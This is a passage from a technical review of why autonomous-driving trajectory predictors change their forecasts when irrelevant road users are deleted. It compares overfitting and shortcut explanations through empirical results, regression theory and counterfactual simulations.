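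They also don't report the error on the training scenes, so it is unclear how much the models overfitted at each dataset size. It seems likely that they could overfit heavily to the smallest subset, since MultiPath++ has 125 million parameters and 10% of the data is about 49,000 scenes. But the relative sensitivity was still 25% with all the data, and going from half the data to all of it lowered the sensitivity by only about 3 percentage points. Either the models trained on all the data still memorised a lot, or something else accounts for much of the remaining sensitivity.

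Two later studies also varied the training data. In *CaDeT*, Pourkeshavarz, Zhang and Rasouli (2024) describe a model designed to separate causal from spurious features. When they deleted the non-causal agents from Waymo scenes, the model's relative sensitivity was about 11% after training on half the data and 8% after training on all of it. This agrees with the 2022 result, although two data sizes are not much evidence of a trend.

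They also trained their model and an existing one, Forecast-MAE, on 50%, 80% and 100% of Argoverse 2, another large driving dataset, and then attacked the models by altering the agents' recorded motion. Forecast-MAE became less sensitive with more data, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. For Forecast-MAE trained on half the data, average minADE rose by 0.416 metres, from 0.761 to 1.177, but the table lists an average absolute change, Abs(Δ), of 0.259 metres. An average of absolute changes cannot be smaller than the net change. Several other entries have the same problem.

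In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on Argoverse 2 with models trained on rounD, a smaller set of recordings from German roundabouts. They tested both on roundabouts, with and without attacks that altered the recorded motion. Under the strongest attack on Wayformer, minADE rose from 1.36 to 10.23 metres for the version trained on rounD and from 3.21 to 8.33 metres for the version trained on Argoverse 2. The researchers suggest that the larger and more varied dataset made the models more robust. However, they designed the attacks against the versions trained on rounD, which puts those versions at a disadvantage.

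The model's design also mattered a great deal. The prediction error of another model, ADAPT, rose only from 1.74 to 2.32 metres when it was trained on rounD and attacked directly. Both models were trained on the same roundabout data, so the amount of data cannot explain why ADAPT's error rose so much less.

### Model size

A model with more parameters can memorise more, so if memorisation causes the failures, larger models might be more sensitive to perturbation. The 2022 results don't follow that order. MultiPath++, with 125 million parameters, had the highest relative sensitivity, at 37.5%, but the same architecture trained to predict all agents had the lowest, at 25.1%. Wayformer, with 42 million parameters, scored 25.7%, and Scene Transformer, with 15 million, scored 26.8%. The last three figures are so close that retraining the models could easily change their order.

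The order looks different when measured in metres. Among the three models that predicted only the recording car, Abs(Δ) was 0.067 for the smallest, 0.101 for the middle one and 0.141 for the largest. This fits the overfitting explanation, but three models would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The three also differ in internal design, and Scene Transformer uses a different coordinate system from the other two. Any of these differences could matter more than size.

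The two versions of MultiPath++ are a better comparison because they share an architecture. Training on all agents gives a model several paths to learn from each scene instead of one, which ought to make memorising harder. Relative sensitivity fell by 12 percentage points, but only because the original error more than doubled, and sensitivity in metres rose. Relative sensitivity changed little in other designs. It was 26.8% and 26.6% for the two versions of the marginal form of Scene Transformer. In tests by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, it was about 21% for MTR trained only on the recording car and 20% for MTR trained on all agents.

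Results from different studies are even harder to compare by model size or training data. Jost and colleagues trained the same MTR on a fifth of the Waymo data and found a relative sensitivity of 12.7%, lower than in the other study. The difference more likely comes from the two studies measuring different things than from less data making the model more robust, since the original minADE was 0.384 metres in one and about 0.67 in the other.

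Even within one study, comparing models on a single training run can be misleading. Schumann and colleagues trained four models nine times each, holding out a different ninth of Argoverse 2 every time. AutoBot's accuracy varied widely between runs, while Wayformer's hardly changed. When accuracy was measured for all agents jointly, FJMP beat Wayformer on some splits and lost to it on others. These results are for ordinary accuracy, not sensitivity, but they are a reason to distrust small differences between models trained only once.

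Wang and Liu avoided some of these problems by comparing two sizes of the same language model. Without an attack, the version with 13 billion parameters had a position error of 0.70 metres, against 0.88 for the version with 7 billion. Under attack, their errors were nearly equal, at 0.90 and 0.89. The larger model was more sensitive to the attack, and Wang and Liu suggest that it may have overfitted to particular correlations between features. However, its better accuracy on validation samples counts against overfitting in the strict sense. Its advantage carried over to new motorway scenes but disappeared when a neighbouring vehicle's data were wrong.

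### How much overfitting remains at larger scale

The number of parameters shows how much a model could memorise, but a more direct sign of how much it has memorised is the gap between its loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) on training scenes and on validation scenes. In *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both losses for models that generate traffic movements step by step. They trained four sizes of model on 10% of the Waymo data, on all of it, and on a version enlarged eightfold by augmentation (adding altered copies of existing scenes). Each cell of the table gives the training loss first and the validation loss second.

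| Parameters | 10% of the data | All the data | Augmented data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 million | 1.72 / 1.72 | 1.59 / 1.60 | 1.54 / 1.52 |
| 3.7 million | 1.53 / 1.65 | 1.50 / 1.51 | 1.47 / 1.48 |
| 5.3 million | 1.51 / 1.66 | 1.48 / 1.50 | 1.43 / 1.48 |
| 11.6 million | 1.52 / 1.64 | 1.44 / 1.49 | 1.37 / 1.49 |

With scarce data, every model but the smallest fitted the training scenes noticeably better than new ones. With all the data, this gap nearly closed but was still 0.05 for the largest model. On the augmented data, increasing the model's size from 5.3 to 11.6 million parameters lowered the training loss from 1.43 to 1.37 but raised the validation loss from 1.48 to 1.49. The researchers describe this as a sign of overfitting and used the 5.3-million-parameter model for their other experiments.

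This kind of gap can appear without a rise in the error on new scenes, so it is not quite overfitting in the strict sense. In the 10% column, the three larger models have a clear gap but almost the same validation loss. They had learned details of the training scenes that were useless elsewhere, and those details could still make a model react when irrelevant agents disappear. The twelve models in the table would be well suited to testing this, because they share an architecture and range from no gap to a large one, but the scaling experiments in *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* did not include perturbed scenes.

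The largest of these models also has only 11.6 million parameters, less than a tenth of MultiPath++'s 125 million. If it shows the first signs of overfitting on Waymo data, it's no surprise that MultiPath++ overfitted early in a long run, although the two designs are too different for a close comparison.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a study from Waymo, used 447,000 hours of human driving, roughly 800 times as much as the public Waymo dataset. The researchers divided this into 541 million training examples and trained 84 models with between 0.9 and 118 million parameters. The largest was slightly smaller than the 2022 model MultiPath++. As they increased training compute, growing the model and dataset together, validation loss kept falling. Training loss also correlated strongly with measures such as minADE.

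In their results, the validation loss for a fixed amount of computation falls as models get larger and then rises again. The biggest models on each curve did worse because they use more computation on each example, so they saw too few examples for the same total computation. This U-shaped curve is easy to mistake for overfitting, but it does not necessarily mean that the biggest models memorised their training data.

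Classical overfitting therefore looks like a small problem at this scale, though the study doesn't rule it out. The improvement in loss began to level off at the largest compute budgets. Baniodeh and colleagues list several possible reasons, including repeated passes over the same data and overlap between examples, which started every 1.5 seconds within each 30-second recording. Both would give a model more chances to memorise. Baniodeh and colleagues also note that in 2025 Yao and colleagues, who had much less computation and did not disclose the size of their dataset, reported overfitting in their largest models.

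Baniodeh and colleagues also tested their models as planners in simulated traffic. A run counted as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Needless braking like that of the overfitted MultiPath++ could therefore count as a failure. Models trained with more computation had fewer failures. But the simulations did not remove irrelevant road users, so they did not test whether removing them would change how the models drove.

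Neither scaling study measured the effect of deleting agents. This test would be especially informative for the Waymo models. If sensitivity comes mainly from memorised patterns, a model with 118 million parameters and 447,000 hours of training data should hardly react when non-causal agents are deleted. If it comes from shortcuts, much of the reaction should remain, because the added recordings also show parked cars along the kerb.

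### From hypothesis to cited cause

Later papers have often treated the question as settled. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues write that the poor generalisation of prediction models is "mainly attributed" to their tendency to overfit to spurious correlations. Their abstract also attributes the models' weakness under small perturbations largely to overfitting. For the claim about generalisation, they cite the 2022 study by Roelofs and colleagues, who did not rank overfitting above their other three hypotheses.

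Pourkeshavarz and colleagues also write that larger models and datasets cannot effectively solve the problem, citing a 2020 paper by Sagawa and colleagues on models with very many parameters. This is difficult to reconcile with their first claim. Their own experiments and the 2022 study both found that more data reduced sensitivity. If more data made no difference, that would be evidence that the models rely on shortcuts rather than memorised patterns.

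Other researchers have inferred overfitting without measuring it. Schumann and colleagues found that several models predicted worse when they received an agent's past positions every 0.1 seconds instead of every 0.25, and concluded that the finer detail had led the models to overfit to tiny differences. This is plausible, but they compared only errors on test scenes. Without the training error, they could not tell whether the models had memorised the detail or the longer input was just harder to learn from. Jost and colleagues found that unhelpful agents did more harm in validation scenes than in training scenes, and more cautiously say only that this "hints at overfitting".

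*Curb Your Attention* (2024), which shares an author with *CaDeT*, describes the problem differently. It says that existing models are highly accurate but "often heavily rely on spurious features" such as the behaviour of non-causal agents. The paper still states this as fact, and "heavily" is a strong word when the deletions reduce most models' accuracy by less than a tenth. But the description fits a shortcut better than a memorised pattern, since a model can rely on a shortcut and remain accurate on ordinary validation scenes.

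## Mathematical models of how irrelevant features are learned

In small mathematical models, overfitting and reliance on irrelevant features are separate faults, and reducing one can make the other worse. Researchers can check this because they choose the true influence of every input and can calculate the effect of each training choice. In some settings, though, memorisation causes a model to keep relying on a shortcut.

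### A regression with one core and one spurious feature

Suppose a model predicts how hard a driver will brake from how hard the car directly ahead is braking, $x$, and how hard a car in the next lane is braking, $s$. Only $x$ influences the driver, so $x$ is the core feature and $s$ is a spurious feature. The two have a correlation of 0.8 because the same traffic light often stops both lanes. Both are measured relative to their averages and have a variance of 1. The driver's braking is $y = x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance 1.

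The model's forecast is $w_x x + w_s s$, and the correct weights are 1 and 0. Ridge regression, a standard method, chooses the weights that minimise

$$\text{mean}\left[(y - w_x x - w_s s)^2\right] + \lambda\,(w_x^2 + w_s^2)$$

where $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. Developers use penalties like this to limit overfitting, because a model often needs large weights to fit the accidents of its training sample. With unlimited data, the best weights are

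$$w_x = \frac{0.36 + \lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2 - 0.64}, \qquad w_s = \frac{0.8\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2 - 0.64}$$

With no penalty, the spurious weight is exactly 0, despite the correlation of 0.8. The model already has $x$, so $s$ adds nothing. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the weights are 0.81 and 0.14, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ they are 0.53 and 0.25. The penalty applies to the squares of the weights, so it is cheaper to divide the work between two features that usually move together. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the squares add up to 0.67 instead of 1, for a small loss of accuracy. (The spurious weight peaks at $\lambda = 0.6$ and then falls, because a very strong penalty shrinks everything.)

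This is a shortcut. It cannot be overfitting, because with unlimited data there is no particular sample to overfit.

Without the penalty, the spurious weight learned from $n$ scenes averages 0 over many possible samples. In any one sample, however, the noise happens to correlate slightly with $s$, and the model memorises this pattern as a nonzero weight. The weight's standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{0.36\,n}$, which is 0.17 for 100 scenes and 0.017 for 10,000. The 0.36 is the share of the variance in $s$ that $x$ does not account for, and the two features are harder to tell apart when this share is smaller.

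Deleting the spurious feature means setting $s$ to its average, 0. The table shows how this changes the excess error, which is the mean squared error beyond the unavoidable noise.

| Model | Average spurious weight | Scatter between samples | Excess error | Excess error after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited data, λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited data, λ = 0.1 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.037 |
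| Unlimited data, λ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.094 | 0.217 |
| 100 scenes, λ = 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| 10,000 scenes, λ = 0 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |

Because $s$ has a variance of 1, deletion typically changes the forecast by the size of the spurious weight. That change is 0.14 for the shortcut at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.17 for the pattern memorised from 100 scenes. A measure that ignores the direction of changes, such as Abs(Δ), could hardly distinguish the two.

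The direction of the change in the forecast is more informative. Take a scene in which both cars brake 2 units harder than average. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, deletion always lowers the forecast, from 1.89 to 1.61. With 100 scenes and no penalty, the direction depends on the sample. The forecast typically falls from 2.07 to 1.73 if the spurious weight came out at +0.17, and typically rises from 1.93 to 2.27 if it came out at −0.17.

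Deletion also nearly triples the excess error of the model with $\lambda = 0.1$, because $s$ was making up for some of the weight missing from $x$. The model trained on 100 scenes also loses some accuracy, though less, which may be surprising for a memorised pattern. If $s$ were unrelated to $x$, deleting it would halve the excess error, from 0.02 to 0.01. But $s$ and $x$ have a correlation of 0.8, so the chance errors in their weights partly cancel, and deleting $s$ removes that cancellation. A small loss of accuracy after a deletion therefore does not prove that a model was using a shortcut.

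### The penalty that predicts best

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a general version of this trade-off. Their inputs have a core part $x$ and a spurious part $s$, each made up of $d$ numbers, and the outcome $g$ depends linearly on $x$ plus noise. To measure spurious reliance, they keep the spurious part of an example, replace the core part with an unrelated one, $\tilde{x}$, and calculate

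$$C = \text{Cov}\left(f([\tilde{x}, s]),\ g\right)$$

where $f$ is the trained model and $g$ is still the outcome of the original example. If the model ignores $s$, then $C$ is 0, because nothing else in the altered input is related to $g$. In the braking example $C$ is $0.8\,w_s$, or 0.11 at $\lambda = 0.1$. A driving version of this test would put the background traffic from one scene around a target agent from another. It would then check whether the forecast shifts towards what the driver in the background's own scene did.

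Bombari and Mondelli show that with no penalty, $C$ averages exactly 0 over the noise if there are enough examples for the regression to have a unique solution. The fitted weights then equal the true weights plus a term that comes only from the noise. If the inputs are also Gaussian with a well-behaved covariance, and the number of examples grows faster than $d$, then $C$ is close to 0 in almost every individual sample too.

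With a penalty, and with $n$ growing in proportion to $d$, $C$ settles close to a fixed value:

$$C \approx \theta^{*\top}\Sigma\,(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1} P\,\Sigma\,\theta^{*}, \qquad 1 - \frac{\lambda}{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\,\text{tr}\left[(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\Sigma\right]$$

Here $\theta^*$ holds the true weights, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs, and $P$ keeps only the spurious coordinates. The effective penalty $\tau$ equals $\lambda$ when data are unlimited and exceeds $\lambda$ when data are scarce.

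Their most important result for the overfitting explanation is that tuning the penalty on ordinary validation data can make a model rely more on the spurious features than it would with a weaker penalty. If there are more examples than inputs, a small penalty always lowers the error on ordinary test data, and a large enough one raises it. If the core features are also uncorrelated with each other and have equal variance, $C$ rises with the penalty up to some value $\lambda_C$. With enough examples per input, the penalty that gives the lowest test error lies between 0 and $\lambda_C$, so a weaker penalty would give a lower $C$.

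The braking example behaves this way even with 20 scenes, far fewer than the proof requires. The best penalty is then about 0.1. Compared with no penalty, it reduces overfitting, lowering the scatter of the spurious weight from about 0.4 to under 0.3, but it also creates a shortcut by raising the average weight from 0 to about 0.14. With 100 scenes, the best penalty is only about 0.02 and the average spurious weight is about 0.04, so this kind of shortcut fades as data are added, provided that someone retunes the penalty.

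Stopping training early has a similar effect to a ridge penalty. In the braking example with unlimited data, gradient descent starting from weights of 0 learns what the two cars have in common nine times as fast as it learns the difference between them, because the variance along those two directions is 1.8 and 0.2. The spurious weight therefore climbs to about 0.34 before falling back towards 0. Longer training removes this shortcut, although with a finite sample it also increases the chance scatter in the weights. Under the overfitting explanation, reliance on the irrelevant feature should grow when training goes on too long, but here the systematic part of that reliance shrinks.

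Neural networks differ from this in that they can rely on spurious features even with almost no penalty. Bombari and Mondelli found substantial reliance in a two-layer network trained on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks. They explain this reliance with a simplified network whose first layer has fixed random weights. When this network has far more parameters than training examples, its predictions match those of a linear regression with a penalty, even if the developer set none. This built-in penalty depends on how nonlinear the network's units are, and it shrinks as examples are added. In one test with 2,000 examples, the penalty was about 0.05 for a common type of unit, and the model relied on the spurious features. For a nearly linear unit, it was about 0.005, and the reliance almost vanished.

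They also found that models rely more on spurious features that are simple, meaning that their variation follows a few dominant directions. Blurring that structure in the backgrounds of the boat and truck photographs reduced the reliance but increased the ordinary test error. A row of parked cars along a kerb is probably a simple feature in this sense.

### When memorising exceptions protects a shortcut

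*The Pitfalls of Memorization* reaches almost the opposite conclusion about memorisation, using a classification problem. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and three kinds of input:

- a core feature centred on the label;
- a spurious feature centred on an attribute that matches the label in 90% of training examples but only 50% of test examples;
- noise features, which are different in every example and related to nothing.

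The spurious feature is on a larger scale than the core feature, so the model learns it sooner.

Without the noise features, the model first relies on the spurious feature and soon classifies the 90% correctly. Nearly all the remaining error then comes from the exceptions, and the model can reduce it only by shifting weight to the core feature. It ends up classifying new examples correctly, whichever attribute they have. With the noise features, the model can instead get the exceptions right by memorising each one's noise. The training error then reaches zero while the model still relies on the spurious feature, so there is no error left to reduce by learning the core one.

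The paper proves this for a linear classifier as the number of training examples $n$ goes to infinity and the weight penalty goes to zero more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$. The attribute must match the label in more than 50.1% of training examples. The classifier is right on practically every new example if the noise features vanish, but otherwise it predicts the attribute instead of the label. The pro​of of the second result also requires many more noise features than $\log n$ and a spurious feature large enough for the model to learn it faster than the noise.

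Suppose cars in the next lane brake with the target agent in 90% of scenes, and in the other 10% they brake for a separate reason, such as a queue for a turning lane. A model that cannot memorise the 10% has to learn to use the traffic light. If a model can recognise each of those scenes by its arrangement of parked cars, it can fit the training data without using the light, by relying on the adjacent cars in the remaining scenes. It would then fail when the adjacent cars disappear, and memorisation would be an indirect cause of the failure.

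Limiting memorisation reduces shortcuts in this classifier but increases them in the ridge regression. The effect depends on whether the model can fit its training scenes almost perfectly. The classifier can fit every example, whereas the proof for the best ridge penalty assumes more examples than inputs, so the regression cannot memorise exceptions one by one. Driving models trained on a lot of data may be closer to the regression. The traffic-generation models trained on the full Waymo dataset had nearly the same loss on training and validation scenes, so they had not memorised most of the exceptions. But those models were small, and the result may not hold for larger ones.

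Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied how model size affects reliance on spurious correlations. They trained image classifiers on two tasks with such a correlation built in: recognising blond hair, which mostly belongs to women in the data, and telling waterbirds from landbirds, which mostly appear against matching backgrounds. They gave extra weight to rare combinations, such as blond men, and recorded the error on the group the model classified worst.

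Larger models had lower average error on new images from the same source, but higher error on the worst-performing group. In the hair task, error on that group was 25.6% for the smallest network and over 60% for networks large enough to fit every training image. In the bird task, it was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for models that fit every training image. Because average error fell, this is not overfitting in the strict sense.

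Sagawa and colleagues' explanation is that training favours solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. Suppose the spurious feature is misleading in 5% of 10,000 training examples, and the core feature is noisy enough to mislead in 16%. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorise roughly 500 exceptions, compared with roughly 1,600 for one that uses the core feature, so training favours the spurious feature. They prove a linear version in which worst-group error is at least two thirds when there are enough noise features to memorise with, and below a quarter when there are none. The proof requires extreme conditions, with at least 2,000 ordinary examples for every exception and a spurious feature that is almost free of noise.

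Pourkeshavarz and colleagues cite this paper to argue that scale cannot solve the problem for driving, but it only partly supports that claim. Increasing network size did harm when the researchers gave extra weight to the rare groups. With ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every size. The balance of the data also mattered more than the amount. When the researchers discarded most of the common examples in the hair task, keeping 3.4% of the data, a large network's worst-group error was only 15.1%.

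Larger models do not always do worse on rare groups. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) reports that, in the setting it analyses, extra parameters always improve predictions for rare groups in a simplified network whose first layer has fixed random weights. In linear regression, they can worsen them when the signal is strong relative to the noise. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), which is closer to Sagawa and colleagues' account, finds that a small set of neurons in deep networks memorises the exceptions, making the networks accurate on such examples in training but not in testing.

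### Memorising features that carry no information

Unlike the car in the next lane, the parked cars two streets away have no relation to the driver's path even on average. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, analyse this case, in which the spurious part of the input is independent of the outcome. They take the spurious part of a training example, combine it with an unrelated core part, and check whether the model's output still correlates with that example's outcome $g$. Any correlation must come from memory. For models that fit their training data exactly, they derive the bound

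$$\text{Cov} \le \gamma\,\sqrt{R}\,\sqrt{\text{Var}(g)}$$

where $R$ is the model's mean squared error on new data and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how similar the altered example looks to the original from the model's point of view. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the outcome has a variance of 1, an error of 0.16 allows a covariance of up to 0.2, and an error of 0.04 allows only 0.1. Memorisation of this kind therefore has to weaken as the model gets better at predicting new examples.

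In experiments, Bombari and Mondelli surrounded training images with random noise and then showed the trained model only the noise. The model often still predicted the right label, but less often as they added training images, while accuracy on new images improved. This held for several kinds of neural network. Their theory also predicts more memorisation when the irrelevant part makes up a larger share of the input. That could matter for driving scenes, where only 13% of agents are causal on average.

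This bound is the best theoretical support for the overfitting explanation because it directly links memorised features to error on new data. No such bound applies to shortcuts, because they help to lower that error.

An irrelevant feature that hardly varies in the training data can get a large weight by chance. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) analyses regressions that read information out of the internal activity of neural networks. In its analysis, a feature unrelated to the outcome gets a chance weight of about $\sigma_y / (\sigma_s\sqrt{n})$ if there is no penalty, where $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_s$ are the standard deviations of the outcome and the feature, and $n$ is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and standard deviations of 1 for the outcome and 0.01 for the feature, the weight is about 1. A ridge penalty of 0.01 reduces it to about 0.01. A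 penalty can therefore suppress reliance on chance correlations even while it creates a shortcut elsewhere.

In ordinary scenes, a weight of 1 on such a feature moves the forecast by only about 0.01, so it barely affects validation error. But if a perturbation changes the feature by 1, the forecast also changes by 1. In city recordings, the presence of traffic may be such a feature, and deleting every non-causal agent changes it drastically. The resulting failure would need both a memorised weight and an unfamiliar scene, so it would not clearly support or contradict link 3, the claim that the errors come from the use of irrelevant agents and not from the strangeness of the altered scene.

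### Shortcuts without a sample to overfit

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives the clearest proof that a network can learn a shortcut without overfitting. It analyses a two-layer network that trains on fresh data at every step, so no example is repeated. The correct label depends on whether two of the inputs have the same value. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in most examples.

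The network starts learning the shortcut first because the shortcut predicts the label on its own, while the two core inputs predict it only in combination. The network's reliance on the shortcut grows exponentially. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, those examples barely change its weights, and it almost stops learning the correct rule. If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions. This happens even with enough data for the network to learn the rule if the shortcut were absent.

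The proof covers only very strong correlations, where the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with more exceptions, the network eventually learned the rule but also kept the shortcut in a separate group of neurons. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a related proof that, early in training, a simplified network learns a strong and frequent spurious feature faster than the core feature. This is a reason to test driving models' early checkpoints as well as their late ones.

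### Predictions that separate the two

Together, these models suggest tests that researchers could run on driving models.

| Test | Expected for a memorised pattern | Expected for a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on a separate sample of scenes | The same deletion moves forecasts in unrelated directions | The same deletion moves forecasts the same way |
| Add scenes from the same cities | The effect shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ | Much of the effect can remain |
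| Put a scene's background traffic around a new target agent | The forecast shifts towards the background's original outcome only if the model trained on that scene | The forecast shifts that way for new backgrounds too |
| Tune the model on ordinary validation scenes | The effect weakens | The effect can grow |

Retraining is probably the most informative test. Train models A and B on scenes that do not overlap, delete the same agents from the same validation scenes, and record the signed change in each forecast, such as the change in distance travelled. The share of the sensitivity that recurs is

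$$r = \frac{\text{mean}\left(\Delta^A_i\,\Delta^B_i\right)}{\text{mean}\left(\Delta_i^2\right)}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in scene $i$ and the lower average covers both models. Purely memorised reliance gives an $r$ near 0, and a pure shortcut gives an $r$ near 1. In the braking example with 20 scenes and the best penalty, $r$ is about 0.2, so about four fifths of the squared change comes from chance. Retraining from a new random starting point on the same scenes would be a weaker test, because the same coincidences would still be in the data.

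A high $r$ would rule out memorisation as the main cause, but it would not prove that the cause was a shortcut. Two models might react the same way to a nearly empty road because both were trained on few such roads.

The prediction about adding data needs qualifying, because in the ridge regression the shortcut also fades with more data if developers keep retuning the penalty. It persists when the core feature is hard to learn, as in the network trained on fresh data, or hard to observe. Suppose the model in the braking example receives only noisy measurements of the car ahead. With unlimited data and no penalty, the best spurious weight is $0.8v/(0.36 + v)$, where $v$ is the variance of the measurement noise. This weight is 0.17 when $v$ is 0.1 and 0.47 when $v$ is 0.5. More data cannot remove it, because using the next lane gives the best forecast under ordinary conditions. *Freeze then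 Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022) similarly finds that models learn core features well only when those features are less noisy than the spurious ones.

Driving has many noisy core features, such as a pedestrian half hidden by a van, so models trained on even the largest datasets should still rely somewhat on other agents. In the 2022 data-size test, training on ten times as many scenes halved Abs(Δ), whereas under pure memorisation it would have fallen to about a third.

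### From linear models to predicted paths

None of these proofs covers a model that outputs six candidate paths. They cover regressions that predict a single number and classifiers that choose between two labels. A trajectory model does something like both, because it selects manoeuvres and places each path to within centimetres.

The difference between classification and regression matters because shortcuts cause different kinds of error in each. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut to Nowhere*, built a classification task and a regression task from images of digits, with the same spurious link to background colour. When the colour was misleading, the classifier was either right or completely wrong, while the regression's error grew smoothly with the distance between the true answer and the answers that usually went with that colour. A trajectory model could fail in either way. A shortcut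 might shift every candidate path by a few centimetres, or it might remove the only candidate that turned right. The deletion results look like a mixture of the two, with most changes under 0.1 metres and rare ones of several metres.

The loss function may also matter. Training often rewards only the candidate path closest to the true one, so a model can cover an exception with a spare candidate, without memorising the scene or learning what caused the exception. That would weaken the pressure to learn the core feature, which removes the shortcut in the classification model.

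Deletion is also less disruptive in the regressions than in driving scenes. Setting $s$ to 0 gives it its most typical value, whereas deleting forty cars may produce a scene unlike any in the training data. The regressions therefore explain little about failures caused by unfamiliar inputs, except for features that hardly vary.

Finally, the theory permanently classifies each input as core or spurious. On a real road, a car in the next lane is irrelevant until it starts to pull across, and a model has to monitor the car to detect that change. Even a model that doesn't rely on spurious features might therefore change its forecast slightly when the car is removed from the input, for example by making less allowance for a cut-in.

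## Simulations in which the true influence of each agent is known

A recording shows only one outcome. If a driver waited at a junction while a van went past, nobody can replay that moment without the van to see when he would have set off. The human labels in the deletion experiments are informed guesses about these unobserved outcomes. In a simulator, researchers can run a scene, remove one agent and run it again from the same start. If they change nothing else and the simulation has no random element, the difference between the two runs is that agent's true influence.

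*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) uses this approach in CARLA, a driving simulator. It runs each scene three times, changing only how the camera car drives and whether an event happens, such as a vehicle emerging from a side street. But both vehicles follow fixed scripts, so these runs cannot show how one road user's reaction affects the next.

In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023, revised 2025), Rahimi, Luan and colleagues re-examined the 2022 findings of Roelofs and colleagues using simulated pedestrians who react to one another. They conclude that prediction models are already fairly robust to irrelevant agents, and that a bigger weakness is underestimating the influence of relevant ones.

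### Running each scene with and without an agent

The crowds move according to ORCA, a collision-avoidance model. Each simulated person has a starting position, a speed and a destination, and changes course to avoid other people. Rahimi and colleagues let each person see only nearby people within a 210-degree field of view, so that someone walking behind would usually have no influence. They also made some people follow others, which increased the number of neighbours without influence. The main dataset has 20,000 training scenes and 2,000 test scenes, each with 8 to 18 people in an open area.

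The influence of a removed group $R$ is the average distance between the target's paths in the two runs:

$$\mathcal{E}_R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert y_t - y_t^{R}\rVert$$

Here $y_t$ is the target's position at time step $t$ in the full scene, and $y_t^{R}$ is its position when the group is absent. Rahimi and colleagues removed one neighbour at a time and sorted the neighbours by the result, in the simulator's units of distance (presumably metres):

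- non-causal: an influence below 0.02;
- directly causal: an influence above 0.1 from someone the target could see at some point;
- indirectly causal: an influence above 0.1 from someone the target could never see.

The average training scene has 12 neighbours, of whom 8.35 are directly causal, 0.48 indirectly causal and 1.31 non-causal. The other two or so fall between the thresholds for causal and non-causal.

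### Influence passed along a chain

Rahimi and colleagues first object that the Waymo labels miss indirect influence. In their example, an elderly pedestrian makes a second pedestrian change course, and the second makes the target slow down. Without the elderly pedestrian, the target would have kept its speed.

Roelofs and colleagues accepted this gap, but it can make a deletion test penalise a correct forecast. Suppose the recording car is waiting behind five others. The labellers name only the nearest one, so the deletion removes the four ahead of it. The nearest car would soon drive off and the recording car would follow. A model that predicts this gets a higher minADE because its forecast is compared with the original recording, in which the car stayed still.

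### Irrelevant one at a time, relevant together

The second objection is that agents that don't matter individually can matter as a group. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) gives an example in which a car waits to turn left at a T-junction while two other cars approach. Each approaching car has an influence of zero when removed alone, because the driver still has to wait for the other, but he can go if both are removed.

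In the simulated ORCA crowds, the target often changed course when Rahimi and colleagues removed more than two non-causal neighbours at once. The 2022 test removed all the non-causal agents in a scene, often dozens.

This objection is weaker against human labels than against the simulation's own labels. Roelofs and colleagues pointed out the same problem in 2022 with algorithms that remove one agent at a time, using the example of two pedestrians who block a car's path. They used human judgement instead. A person watching the T-junction would probably identify both approaching cars as influences. Human labels seem more likely to miss the combined effect of many slight influences, such as heavy traffic that makes a driver a little more cautious even though no single car matters.

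Lusvarghi and colleagues avoid the T-junction problem by starting with an empty road and adding one agent at a time. Each approaching car then makes the driver wait, so both count as relevant. But this method would miss the elderly pedestrian, whose influence depends on the second pedestrian being there. Testing agents one at a time, whether by adding or removing them, cannot capture every combination, and a scene with 40 agents has about a trillion of them.

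### How far the right answer could move

Deletion tests assume that the driver would have taken the same path without the deleted agents. Navarro and colleagues still relied on this assumption in 2026, writing that removing background agents "should ideally leave predictions for the ego-agent unchanged". They tested the scenes with the most background agents, where those agents were especially likely to have a combined influence on the driver.

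Researchers only have the driver's recorded path to compare with the new forecast. If the driver would have taken a different path in the altered scene, the resulting error in the minADE can reach but not exceed $\mathcal{E}_R$, the distance between the two paths. The minADE could therefore change by up to $\mathcal{E}_R$ even if every candidate path shifted exactly as the driver's path would have.

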